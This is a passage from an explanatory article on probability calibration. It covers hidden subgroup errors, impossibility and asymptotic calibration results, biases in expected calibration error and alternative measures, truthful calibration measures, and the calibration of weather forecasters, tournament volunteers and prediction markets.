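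The redrawn curve can also hide which kind of error a model makes. Suppose the diagnostic model at the second clinic makes as many 30% forecasts as 70% forecasts, and as many 10% forecasts as 90% ones. Its favoured answer is right 38% of the time when it gives 70% to "healthy" and 90% of the time when it gives 70% to "ill". The average at 70% confidence is therefore 64%, and the average at 90% confidence is 84%. These are close to the overconfident forecaster's 65% and 80%, but this model's probabilities of illness all need to be raised, not made less extreme.

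### Errors that cancel between groups

A calibration curve can lie exactly on the diagonal even when every individual prediction is wrong. Suppose a model predicts the risk of a complication for 2,000 patients. One in ten has a medical history that raises the risk, but the model does not account for it.

| Stated risk | Patients without the history | Patients with the history | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
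| 20% | 162 of 900 (18%) | 38 of 100 (38%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| 60% | 522 of 900 (58%) | 78 of 100 (78%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

The pooled curve is exact, and more data would not change it. For most patients the stated risk is 2 points too high, which hardly matters, but for those with the history it is 18 points too low. A doctor who treats everyone with a stated risk above 30% would leave untreated a hundred patients whose actual risk is 38%. Gopalan and Hu warn that a small group like this barely affects the overall calibration error, so that error can be low even when the group's predictions are far off.

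Drawing a separate curve for each group exposes the error. Xenopoulos and colleagues built an interactive diagram in which an analyst selects a range of values for an input and sees the curve for those cases alone. The analyst still has to suspect which group is miscalibrated. Multicalibration, a stricter standard, requires calibration within many groups at once.

Checking calibration within groups of days can also miss errors. Foster and Vohra imagine weather that repeats two dry days and two wet days forever, with a forecast of a 50% chance of rain every day. The forecasts are calibrated overall, and also on the odd days and the even days taken separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so grouping the days by the weather just before them would reveal the error.

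### Can a forecaster be sure of being calibrated?

We could ask for calibration on every group of days that someone might select before knowing the weather. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian is certain that she will achieve this. Her probabilities obey the laws of probability, and she updates them as each day's weather comes in. She believes that the expected difference between outcome and forecast is zero each day, whatever happened before, so she expects the differences to average out over a long enough selection of days.

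If it has rained on only 40% of the days when the forecaster said 70%, changing her next 70% to 40% seems sensible, but it makes her incoherent. She already knew her record when she arrived at 70%, so the correction gives one event two probabilities on the same information. Dawid thought she should correct her forecasts anyway, and the result made him less confident that the theory of coherence applies everywhere. Joseph Kadane was less worried. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, he argued that coherence only requires beliefs to be consistent with one another, and that no finite record can contradict a belief about the infinite long run.

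Dawid saw one possible solution, a coherent forecaster who takes account of her own record so well that she is calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. He doubted that one could exist but did not rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. Suppose the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 points higher, and if the forecast is above 50%, the chance is 100% minus the forecast. After a forecast of 30% the chance of rain is 80%, and after a forecast of 70% it is 30%. The frequency of rain never matches the forecast, whatever the forecaster does.

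Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, describes a simpler rule that involves no chance, under which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50%. He also recounts a dispute about how much this matters. Mark Schervish showed that every forecasting method fails on uncountably many sequences. Dawid replied that any Bayesian forecaster whose method a computer could carry out assigns the whole set of those sequences a probability of zero. But Belot shows that they are typical in a topologist's sense, because after any finite stretch of weather the snow rule can hold for long enough to ruin the forecaster's record again. These results describe which sequences are possible and give no reason to think that real weather follows one of the bad ones.

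### Calibration without knowledge

Oakes's argument requires that the weather can depend on that day's forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can get around this by randomising. The weather may still depend on her method and on all past forecasts and weather, but not on which forecast she draws that day. Then she can make her long-run calibration error as small as she likes, with a probability as close to one as she likes, on any sequence of outcomes. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* notes that this works even when she is forecasting an opponent's behaviour.

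*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short two-step proof that treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker".

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance. Each day she could work out the probability of rain and round it to the nearest 10%. Rounding puts her off by at most 5 points. If she uses each forecast often enough, chance adds an expected error of no more than another 5, so her calibration error is at most 10 points. A finer grid and more days make it smaller.
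2. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a good reply. The game has finitely many days and finitely many possible forecasts, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. It guarantees that she also has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against every rainmaker, including one whose strategy she doesn't know.

The second step is the surprising one. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but it does not follow that one woman is the mother of all children. The minimax theorem allows this kind of swap only because the game is finite and the players can randomise. Hart reports that journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that the paper appeared seven years after their technical report.

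Hart's proof shows that a strategy exists but doesn't construct one, as other proofs do. According to *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022), one early method randomises between two neighbouring forecasts. To see why two are enough, suppose it has rained on two more of the 40% days than the forecasts implied, and on two fewer of the 50% days. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%. If it rains, choosing 40% worsens the 40% record by 0.6 of a day, while choosing 50% improves the 50% record by 0.5. If it stays dry, choosing 40% improves the 40% record by 0.4, while choosing 50% worsens the 50% record by 0.5. The average worsening is 0.05 in both cases, so an adversary who controlled the weather would gain nothing by choosing one over the other. A finer grid of forecasts reduces the 0.05. She can usually find such a pair because it can never rain less often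 than a forecast of 0% implies or more often than a forecast of 100% implies. Somewhere in between, the records must switch from too much rain to too little, unless one of them is exactly right, in which case she uses that forecast.

The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. Hart shows that N³ days are enough for an expected error of 1/N, which means 1,000 days for 10 percentage points and a million days for 1 point. With N possible forecasts, each is used on about T/N of the T days, and the chance error in a frequency based on T/N days is about √(N/T), which equals 1/N when T = N³. The error therefore shrinks like T^(−1/3). This was the best known rate for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues improved it by an unspecified amount. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, gave the first explicit improvement, to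 about T^(−0.337). If we ignore constants, that lowers the error after a million days from 1 point to 0.95. Hart cites a proof that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than about T^(−0.472), so the best known rate is still far from the proven limit.

*Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) gives the theorem a positive and a negative reading. Long-run frequencies can be predicted without a model of the weather, but this means that good calibration isn't enough to identify a meteorologist. Other tests have the same weakness. In their 2011 review, Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a result after a fixed number of days. If someone who knows the true probabilities would pass such a test at least 95% of the time, then someone who knows only the test can also pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever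 the weather.

Comparing forecasters is easier than testing one alone. If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein can identify her within a fixed number of days. Proper scoring rules such as log loss can also rank two forecasters, but setting a passing score for one requires knowing how unpredictable the weather is. Foster and Vohra's theorem is an unlikely explanation for good calibration over a few hundred forecasts, since even over 1,000 days it guarantees calibration only to within 10 points. Always forecasting the base rate is a much easier way to look calibrated.

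### Acting on the probabilities

Calibration is still just as useful to someone who has to act on the forecasts. Suppose the running table records forecasts of frost, and a fruit grower decides each night whether to cover her trees. Covering them costs 15, and a frost on uncovered trees costs 100. As with the umbrella in the first section, she should cover them whenever the probability of frost is above 15%.

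If she takes the forecasts at face value, she leaves the trees uncovered on the thirty nights with a forecast of 10%. Frost comes on six of them and costs her 600, when covering the trees on all thirty would have cost 450. She covers them on the other 70 nights for 1,050, so her total is 1,650. If the forecast had been the base rate of 47% every night, she would have covered the trees every night for a total of 1,500. The overconfident forecasts have a better Brier score than the constant forecast, 0.20 against 0.25, but they cost this grower 150 more.

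If covering the trees costs 50 instead, the threshold is 50%. The grower leaves them uncovered on the fifty nights with forecasts of 10% or 30% and loses 1,300 to 13 frosts. She spends 2,000 covering them on the forty nights with forecasts of 70% or 90%. The ten nights at 50% cost her 500 either way, so her total is 3,800. With a forecast of 47% every night, she would never cover the trees, and 47 frosts would cost her 4,700. The overconfident forecasts now save her 900, and correcting them would save nothing more, because every stated probability is already on the same side of 50% as the observed frost frequency.

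Miscalibration thus costs a user money only when her threshold lies between a stated probability and the true frequency. In the running table, that affects people with thresholds between 10% and 20%, 30% and 35%, 65% and 70%, or 80% and 90%. A forecaster who serves the public cannot know everyone's threshold. Foster and Hart showed that acting on calibrated forecasts leaves no regret. They also prove the converse, because the regret from acting on a series of forecasts is exactly their calibration error, measured with the costs of the decision. A forecaster must therefore be calibrated to protect every user with bounded stakes from long-run regret.

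## How large is the miscalibration, and how much of it is chance?

The most common way to put a number on miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used it as their main measure. For bins k with n_k of the n forecasts, average forecast p̄_k and observed frequency ȳ_k,

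ECE = Σ (n_k / n) |ȳ_k − p̄_k|.

The running table has gaps of 0.10, 0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.10, so

ECE = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07.

On average, the forecasts were 7 percentage points away from the observed frequencies. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 10 percentage points. Guo and colleagues suggest using this measure for high-risk applications, where the worst case matters more than the average.

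### What luck alone would produce

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster had made the same 100 forecasts. Of her thirty 10% forecasts, three should come true on average, but in any one record the number will often be two or five. The average size of the miss has an exact formula. For n cases with probability p it is

2m · C(n, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^(n − m + 1),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m cases out of n, and m is the smallest whole number above np. With n = 30 and p = 0.1, m is 4 and the average miss is 1.27 events. The table gives the result for every row, along with the range that contains the calibrated forecaster's count at least 90% of the time.

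| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events expected | Events observed | Miss | Average miss by luck | 90% range by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.27 | 1 to 6 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1.61 | 3 to 9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.23 | 2 to 8 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 1.61 | 11 to 17 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 2 | 1.03 | 16 to 20 |

The observed misses add up to 7 events, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster's would add up to 6.75 on average by chance. Such a forecaster would therefore have an average ECE of 0.068, with a standard deviation of about 0.025 from one record to the next, so an ECE of 0.07 on these 100 forecasts is no evidence of miscalibration. The maximum calibration error is even less informative, because chance alone would put the ten forecasts of 50% off by 0.12 on average.

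ECE is biased upward because it adds up absolute gaps, so chance errors in different bins can't cancel. The part due to chance is roughly proportional to √(m/n) for m bins and n forecasts. With 10,000 forecasts split among the bins in the same proportions, it would be about 0.007, so an ECE of 0.07 would be overwhelming evidence of miscalibration.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. They imitated the confidences of a real image classifier but drew the outcomes so that the simulated model was perfectly calibrated. With 200 cases and the usual 15 equal-width bins, ECE was systematically well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least reliable for the models that people most want to certify. The bias can also make ECE too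 low. With a single bin, the errors in the running table cancel, and its ECE is only 0.01.

Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-count bins than with equal-width ones, and proposed using as many bins as possible while the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next. They compared this measure with the standard ECE by using each to choose among three correction methods for ten image classifiers. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true calibration error for seven classifiers with their measure and three with the standard ECE. An older alternative estimates how much chance contributes to the measured error in each bin and subtracts it.

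In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid the upward bias by splitting the data. They use one part to guess whether forecasts near each value are too low or too high. They then average the misses in the other part, counting each as positive if it is in the guessed direction and negative otherwise. If separate data had suggested raising the forecasts of 10% and 30% and lowering those of 70% and 90%, the running table would give 0.07. If the guess for the 30% forecasts had been wrong, it would give 0.05. For a calibrated forecaster, the guesses are independent of chance variation in the second part, so the expected average is zero. Wrong guesses can only lower the expected result, so it never exceeds the true error.

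They tested this on 176 yes-or-no classifiers, with new outcomes drawn from known calibration curves. Most methods that estimated the curve and measured the gaps on the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of their method. Their default version's estimate was typically 84% of the true ECE. But the older methods were better at ranking yes-or-no models by ECE, since a bias that affects every model similarly barely changes their ranking.

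### The direction of the errors

ECE also ignores the pattern of the errors, which in the running table is that of overconfidence. To test for this pattern we can fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on the logits of the forecasts,

logit of the event's probability = a + b × logit of the forecast.

Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. A calibration slope b below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The underconfident forecaster from the last section, who always stated half the correct logit, has a slope of 2. The intercept a reflects errors in the base rate. The diagnostic model at the second clinic, whose logits were all 1.35 too low, has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1.35.

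For the running table, maximum likelihood gives a slope of 0.65 with a standard error of 0.15, and an intercept of almost zero. The fitted line turns a forecast of 90% into 81% and one of 10% into 20%. The slope is 2.3 standard errors below 1, and a calibrated forecaster would get a slope this far from 1, in either direction, 2–3% of the time. So the table contains evidence of overconfidence that ECE couldn't detect.

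A chi-squared test explains the difference. It squares the miss in each row, divides by the variance np(1 − p), and adds up the results. The total for the running table is 6.0, and a calibrated forecaster would average 5, one for each row. But 5.7 of the 6.0 comes from the one pattern that the slope measures, where chance would contribute 1 on average. Testing for errors of every shape at once makes that pattern hard to distinguish from the noise in the other rows. The cumulative plot in the section on drawing curves was inconclusive for the same reason.

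The probability of two or three in a hundred assumes that the analyst had already planned to check the slope when they first saw the table. The slope's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.94, so the overconfidence could be severe or slight. The slope also describes only one kind of error. A curve that passes above and below the diagonal can still have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The regression can't be fitted if even one forecast is exactly 0% or 100%, because the logit of that forecast is infinite.

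### Bands around the curve

A calibration curve is easier to judge if it also shows the range that chance could produce. Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed consistency bars, which mark where the observed frequencies would probably fall if the forecasts were calibrated. A simulation can estimate the bars by keeping the forecasts fixed, repeatedly drawing an outcome for each with its stated probability, and recalculating the frequencies each time. Joining the bars gives a consistency band around the diagonal.

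The last column of the table above gives such bars as counts. All five observed counts are inside their bars, although those for 10% and 90% are right at the edge. Because each bar applies to only one point, a calibrated forecaster would have at least one of her five points outside its bar about 27% of the time. A single stray point on a diagram with many bins is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

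A confidence band surrounds the observed curve instead of the diagonal, and contains the true frequencies compatible with the record. The event happened after 16 of the 20 forecasts of 90%, which gives a 90% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.93 for the true frequency. The interval includes 0.90 but also 0.65, so these twenty cases neither refute nor confirm the forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues offer both kinds of band for their CORP curves. For a confidence band, they simulate outcomes from the fitted curve instead of the forecasts. In their simulations, 90% bands had about 90% coverage or slightly more.

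Finding no significant miscalibration is therefore weak evidence of good calibration, especially in small samples. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) constructs confidence bands for the calibration curve that have guaranteed coverage at any sample size, provided the true curve never decreases. If the whole band lies within a chosen tolerance of the diagonal, the user can conclude that the model is calibrated well enough. A good model is more likely to pass this check as the sample grows, whereas the usual test becomes more likely to reject a model for slight miscalibration.

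Consistency bars and confidence intervals normally assume independent cases. Suppose the twenty 90% forecasts covered ten two-day spells, with the same weather on both days of each spell. The four dry days would then be two dry spells out of ten. A calibrated forecaster would have at least two dry spells out of ten 26% of the time, but at least four dry days out of twenty independent ones only 13% of the time. The bar and the interval should therefore both be about √2 times as wide. If dependence doubled the variance of the counts throughout the running table, the standard error of the slope would rise from 0.15 to 0.21, and the evidence of overconfidence would no longer be convincing.

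If a forecaster sees each outcome before making her next forecast, and uses that information correctly, her errors are uncorrelated even when wet days come in spells. Errors can be correlated when forecasts overlap, as when someone forecasts a week ahead every day, or when one election result settles twenty questions at once. Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, criticised standard tests of weather ensembles for assuming independence. He showed that correlations still decay quickly if the ensemble is reliable, and used this to build tests that allow for them.

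### Splitting the score

A proper score such as the Brier score mixes calibration with other things, but we can separate them. When a forecaster uses a few distinct probabilities p_k, an exact formula due to Allan Murphy divides the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = Σ (n_k/n)(ȳ_k − p_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(ȳ_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ),

where ȳ is the base rate. The parts are miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. For the running table,

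0.202 = 0.006 − 0.053 + 0.249.

The uncertainty of 0.249 is the score from always forecasting the base rate of 47%. The forecaster improves on that by 0.053 by separating more likely cases from less likely ones, and her miscalibration worsens the score by only 0.006. Chance inflates this miscalibration term and could account for all of it, since a calibrated forecaster who made the same forecasts would have an average term of 0.0085.

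A more general version works for any proper scoring rule. Let S be the average score of the forecasts, S_C the average score after replacing each forecast with its recalibrated value, and S_R the score from always forecasting the base rate. Then

S = (S − S_C) − (S_R − S_C) + S_R.

The first bracket is the miscalibration, or how much recalibrating the forecasts would improve the score. The second is the discrimination, and S_R is the uncertainty. For log loss, the running table gives 0.603 = 0.025 − 0.113 + 0.691. Dimitriadis and colleagues argue that the recalibrated values should come from the CORP curve, because then neither the miscalibration nor the discrimination can be negative, which other choices don't guarantee.

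Their rain forecasts for Niamey show why the split is useful.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The raw ensemble separated wet days from dry ones better than the corrected version did, but its miscalibration made it score worse than the base rate. The correction removed 0.048 of miscalibration and lost 0.014 of discrimination, so it improved the score overall. A purely statistical model, which did not use the ensemble, had the best calibration and discrimination.

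### When the error jumps

A tiny change in forecasts can cause a large change in ECE, and more data doesn't fix this. Gopalan and Hu illustrate it with two equally common cases, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A forecaster who says 50% for both is perfectly calibrated, so her ECE is 0. If she instead says 49.9% for the first and 50.1% for the second, her ECE rises to 0.499, because the event never happens when she says 49.9% and always happens when she says 50.1%.

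| Forecast for the dry case | Forecast for the wet case | ECE | Average change needed for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 49.9% | 50.1% | 0.499 | 0.001 |
| 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.501 | 0.001 |

The result depends on the number of bins. With an even number of equal-width bins, a boundary at 50% separates the two forecasts, and the ECE is nearly 0.5. With an odd number, both forecasts fall in the middle bin, and the ECE is zero.

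The last column suggests another measure of miscalibration, the distance to calibration, which Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. Replacing every forecast with its observed frequency would calibrate them perfectly and change them by an average equal to the ECE, so the distance is never larger than the ECE. In the last two rows it is about 500 times smaller.

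The distance can depend on facts that cannot be worked out from the forecasts and outcomes. Suppose a forecaster says 40% in fifty cases and 60% in fifty others, and 25 events happen in each group. The calibration curve is the same however predictable the outcomes were, but the distance can differ. If all the cases are coin flips, and nothing distinguishes those within a group, the only calibrated alternative is to say 50% throughout, at a distance of 0.10. If each outcome was instead predictable from details of the case, we could raise the forecast from 40% to 60% for five of the events and lower it from 60% to 40% for five of the non-events. The groups would then have 20 and 30 events, as forecast, and the average change would be only 10 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.02.

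For this reason, Błasiok and colleagues also defined a lower and an upper distance, the smallest and largest values compatible with the forecasts and outcomes. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the upper distance is at most four times the square root of the lower one. The true distance lies between them, and even unlimited data on forecasts and outcomes alone cannot narrow that range much.

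### Smooth calibration error

The lower distance is easy to approximate with the smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008. It is the largest value of

average of w(p) × (y − p)

over all weight functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and never change by more than the forecast does. If we drop the last condition, the best choice is w = 1 wherever the forecasts are too low and w = −1 wherever they are too high, and the result is ECE. The condition stops w from switching sides between 49.9% and 50.1%. In the two-case example its values there can differ by only 0.002, so the smooth calibration error is 0.0005 instead of 0.499.

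In the running table the best weights fall steadily from 1 at a forecast of 10% to 0.2 at 90%. Multiplying them by the misses gives

(1 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2) / 100 = 0.03.

Błasiok and colleagues proved that the lower distance is always between half and twice the smooth calibration error, so here it is between 0.015 and 0.06. These numbers depend on the outcomes of the 100 cases, so, like ECE, they partly reflect chance.

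A computer can find the smooth calibration error quickly, and the number of cases needed for an accuracy of ε grows like 1/ε², however many different forecasts there are. The true distance is much harder to compute and to estimate. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP, even when the probability of every case is known. A fast method can compute it exactly if all cases are equally common and every outcome is certain, and another can get within any fixed error in general. Estimating the distance from a sample requires at least on the order of √N/ε cases, where N is the number of distinct possible cases. Merely avoiding an overestimate takes on the order of 1/ε³ cases, or about a million for an accuracy of 0.01 if we ignore constants. Gopalan and colleagues similarly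 proved that approximating the upper distance closely takes a sample that grows with the number of different forecasts.

### Measures that reward honesty

Chance also creates a perverse incentive when people use calibration measures to choose between models. If the stated probabilities in the running table were exactly right, a forecaster who reported them would have an average ECE of 0.068. A forecaster who said 46% in all 100 cases would average about 0.03, because all the cases would share one bin and their chance deviations would mostly cancel. A calibration measure is truthful if forecasters can't lower their expected error by departing from the true probabilities. ECE isn't truthful, and *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) showed that no other calibration measure known at the time was either. Replacing all the forecasts with their average never increased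 the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

The Brier score is truthful, but it is not a calibration measure, because it stays above zero even for a calibrated forecaster with unlimited data. Hartline and colleagues wanted a truthful measure that shrinks to zero as the data grow when forecasts are calibrated, but not when they are miscalibrated. They proposed the averaged two-bin calibration error.

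1. Pick a boundary at random between 0 and 1, and divide the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each group, add up the differences between forecast and outcome, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares, divide by n², and average over all possible boundaries.

With a boundary at 40%, the lower group in the running table had four more events than forecast and the upper group had three fewer, which gives (16 + 9) / 10,000 = 0.0025. The average over all boundaries is 0.00154, which happens to be exactly what a calibrated forecaster with these 100 forecasts would average.

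The measure is truthful because the variances of independent outcomes add up. Its expected value is the value it would have with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes, plus Σ p(1 − p)/n² over those probabilities. The first part is zero if the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The second part is the same whatever she reports and however the cases are grouped, so she can't reduce it by being vague. Binned ECE, even with squared gaps, divides each bin's total by the bin's size, so chance contributes more when there are many small bins.

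Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended truthful calibration measures to more than two outcomes in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*. Applying a truthful yes-or-no measure to the confidence in the favoured answer doesn't work, because a model can change which answer it favours. Adding a small penalty for wrong answers fixes this. They also compared versions of an image classifier trained on different amounts of data. Under the standard measure, whether the better classifiers seemed better or worse calibrated depended on whether they used 5 or 2,000 bins. The truthful measures gave the same trend with both.

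Forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast can also manipulate their record by deliberately giving wrong probabilities. Suppose a forecaster says 50% on thirty days when the chance of rain really is 50%, and it rains on 17 of them. If the next four days are certain to be dry, she can say 50% on those too. It has then rained on 17 of 34 days, so her 50% forecasts look perfectly calibrated.

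*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that under any measure that separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts in the long run, a forecaster can sometimes get a better score by lying. Suppose n days with a 50% chance of rain are followed by n days that are certain to be wet. If the first n days all turn out dry, an honest forecaster has said 50% on n days and been wrong to expect any rain. Continuing to say 50% on the wet days makes the record look perfect, because it then rained on half the days with a 50% forecast. This example is enough to prove the result for measures that ignore the order of the days, and a longer argument covers the others.

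But the gain can be tiny because such records are rare. Gokul and colleagues take an existing measure, such as the smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for sampling error, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. Under the new measure, the ratio of an honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest achievable expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of days grows, so the impossibility matters little in practice for long records.

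### Which measure is right?

Qiao writes that there is no consensus on the right measure of miscalibration. Gopalan and Hu say a good measure should keep the benefits of calibration for people who act on the forecasts, be efficient to estimate, change little when the forecasts change little, and work for more than two outcomes. They know of no measure that does all four.

The main conflict is between the first aim and the third. In the last row of the two-case table, the forecaster gives a 50.1% chance of rain when it will be dry and 49.9% when it will be wet. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not will be wrong every time. For her, the ECE of 0.501 is a fair warning, while the smooth calibration error of 0.0005 is badly misleading. Supporters of smooth measures can reply that nobody should act on the third digit of a forecast. Gopalan and colleagues show that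 a decision-maker can protect herself by adding random noise to the forecasts before using them. With noise of up to 10 points either way, the umbrella-carrier would be right about half the time, as she would be if the forecast were 50% every day. But users have to know about the problem and accept somewhat less precise forecasts.

Forecasts with the same ECE can also lead to very different losses for the people who act on them. Gopalan and Hu describe the calibration decision loss, which is the most that anyone whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 could lose by trusting the forecasts instead of replacing each one with the true frequency of the outcome when that forecast is made. It lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, and both extremes are possible. Suppose the ECE is 0.05. If a forecaster always says 50% when the true frequency is 55%, someone could lose 0.10. If her forecasts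 are spread evenly from 5% to 100% and are all 5 points too high, nobody can lose much more than 0.0025, because only a few forecasts fall on the wrong side of any one user's decision threshold. The calibration decision loss suits anyone who cares only about decisions, but like ECE it is hard to estimate from forecasts and outcomes when the forecasts take many different values.

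## How well calibrated are real forecasters?

American weather forecasters gave well-calibrated probabilities of rain by the 1970s, while people answering quiz questions in psychology experiments at the time were mostly overconfident. Prediction markets are close to calibrated on average but miscalibrated on particular subjects. AI systems range from slightly underconfident about football matches to extremely overconfident about solving open problems in mathematics.

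### Weather forecasters and quiz-takers

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, studied forecasters at the US National Weather Service. The calibration curve for four years of rain forecasts in Chicago stays close to the diagonal throughout. The forecasters could consult computer guidance, but the final probabilities were their own judgements. They were far better calibrated than the overconfident forecaster in Brier's 1950 paper.

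*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reviews the laboratory studies. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers (is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?) and state a probability from 50% to 100% that their choice is right. Most were overconfident, and often only about 80% of the answers they called certain were correct. People were most overconfident on hard questions and could be underconfident on easy ones.

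The usual explanation for the contrast is feedback. A weather forecaster learns within a day or so whether it rained, and then makes another forecast of the same kind. Suppose she says 70% on days when the true frequency is 60%. She needs about 84 such forecasts before the gap is twice the typical chance error. If she says 70% once a week, that takes about a year and a half. A political analyst who says 70% twice a year would need 42 years, and people might still disagree about whether some of the predictions had come true.

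Feedback in the laboratory has helped less. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1980 experiment in which people had 45 minutes of calibration training and then 22 hour-long test sessions. That study and a similar one showed some benefit, but it faded and carried over poorly to other tasks. More information doesn't replace feedback. In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, psychologists who read more of a patient's life history became more confident in their diagnoses without becoming correspondingly more accurate.

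Feedback probably explains only part of the difference between rain forecasters and people answering quiz questions. Rain forecasters answer the same kind of question each time and know roughly how often it rains in each season. Quiz questions have no such base rate, and some psychologists have objected that experimenters pick questions with surprising answers, which would make even well-calibrated people look overconfident.

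### A tournament with training and scores

Moore and colleagues tested whether better conditions could make people calibrated when forecasting world politics. In earlier work by Tetlock, political experts had been persistently overconfident, but they had no training, no reward for accuracy and little timely feedback. Moore and colleagues used data from a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. The organisers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, trained some volunteers, and put some into teams that communicated online.

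On average, forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 3 percentage points, with the largest gap among the most confident forecasts. Confidence and accuracy rose together as news came in. In a training session of about an hour, forecasters were advised to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions, use statistical models where possible, and watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution. The training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training and teamwork together reduced it to 1 point.

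The number of forecasts makes these figures look more precise than they are. There were over 1,400 forecasts per question, and all the forecasts on a question were settled by the same outcome. If the forecasters on each question had all been right or wrong together, the chance error in their overall accuracy could have been as large as 2.7 points, nearly the size of the measured overconfidence. The effect of training is more reliable, because trained and untrained volunteers faced the same questions, so luck with the outcomes affected both groups.

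### A million market forecasts

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so users read a price of 70 cents as a 70% probability. In the largest study of such forecasts, published in *PNAS* in October 2026, a team under Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi, the play-money market Manifold, and Metaculus, where people state probabilities without trading. The forecasts spanned ten years, twelve domains, and horizons from hours to years.

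Overall, events that forecasting platforms gave a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to a study abstract that Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. The platforms were biased in some domains, however. NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report on the study, *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), says their probabilities were too high for events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for events in elections.

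These directions depend on how the questions are worded. A market that overestimates the chance that a ceasefire will collapse is also underestimating the chance that it will hold. Questions about conflict and technology usually ask whether something dramatic will happen, so the bias there may be a tendency to expect too much change.

The forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate later mainly because discrimination improved, meaning traders got better at telling which events would happen.

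Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found larger errors by looking at subjects and horizons separately. Le used 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, and fitted the logistic regression from the last section to each group of trades. A calibration slope above 1 indicates underconfidence, and a slope below 1 indicates overconfidence. The table gives some of the Kalshi slopes by time left until the contract closed.

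| Subject | Under 1 hour | 1–2 days | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
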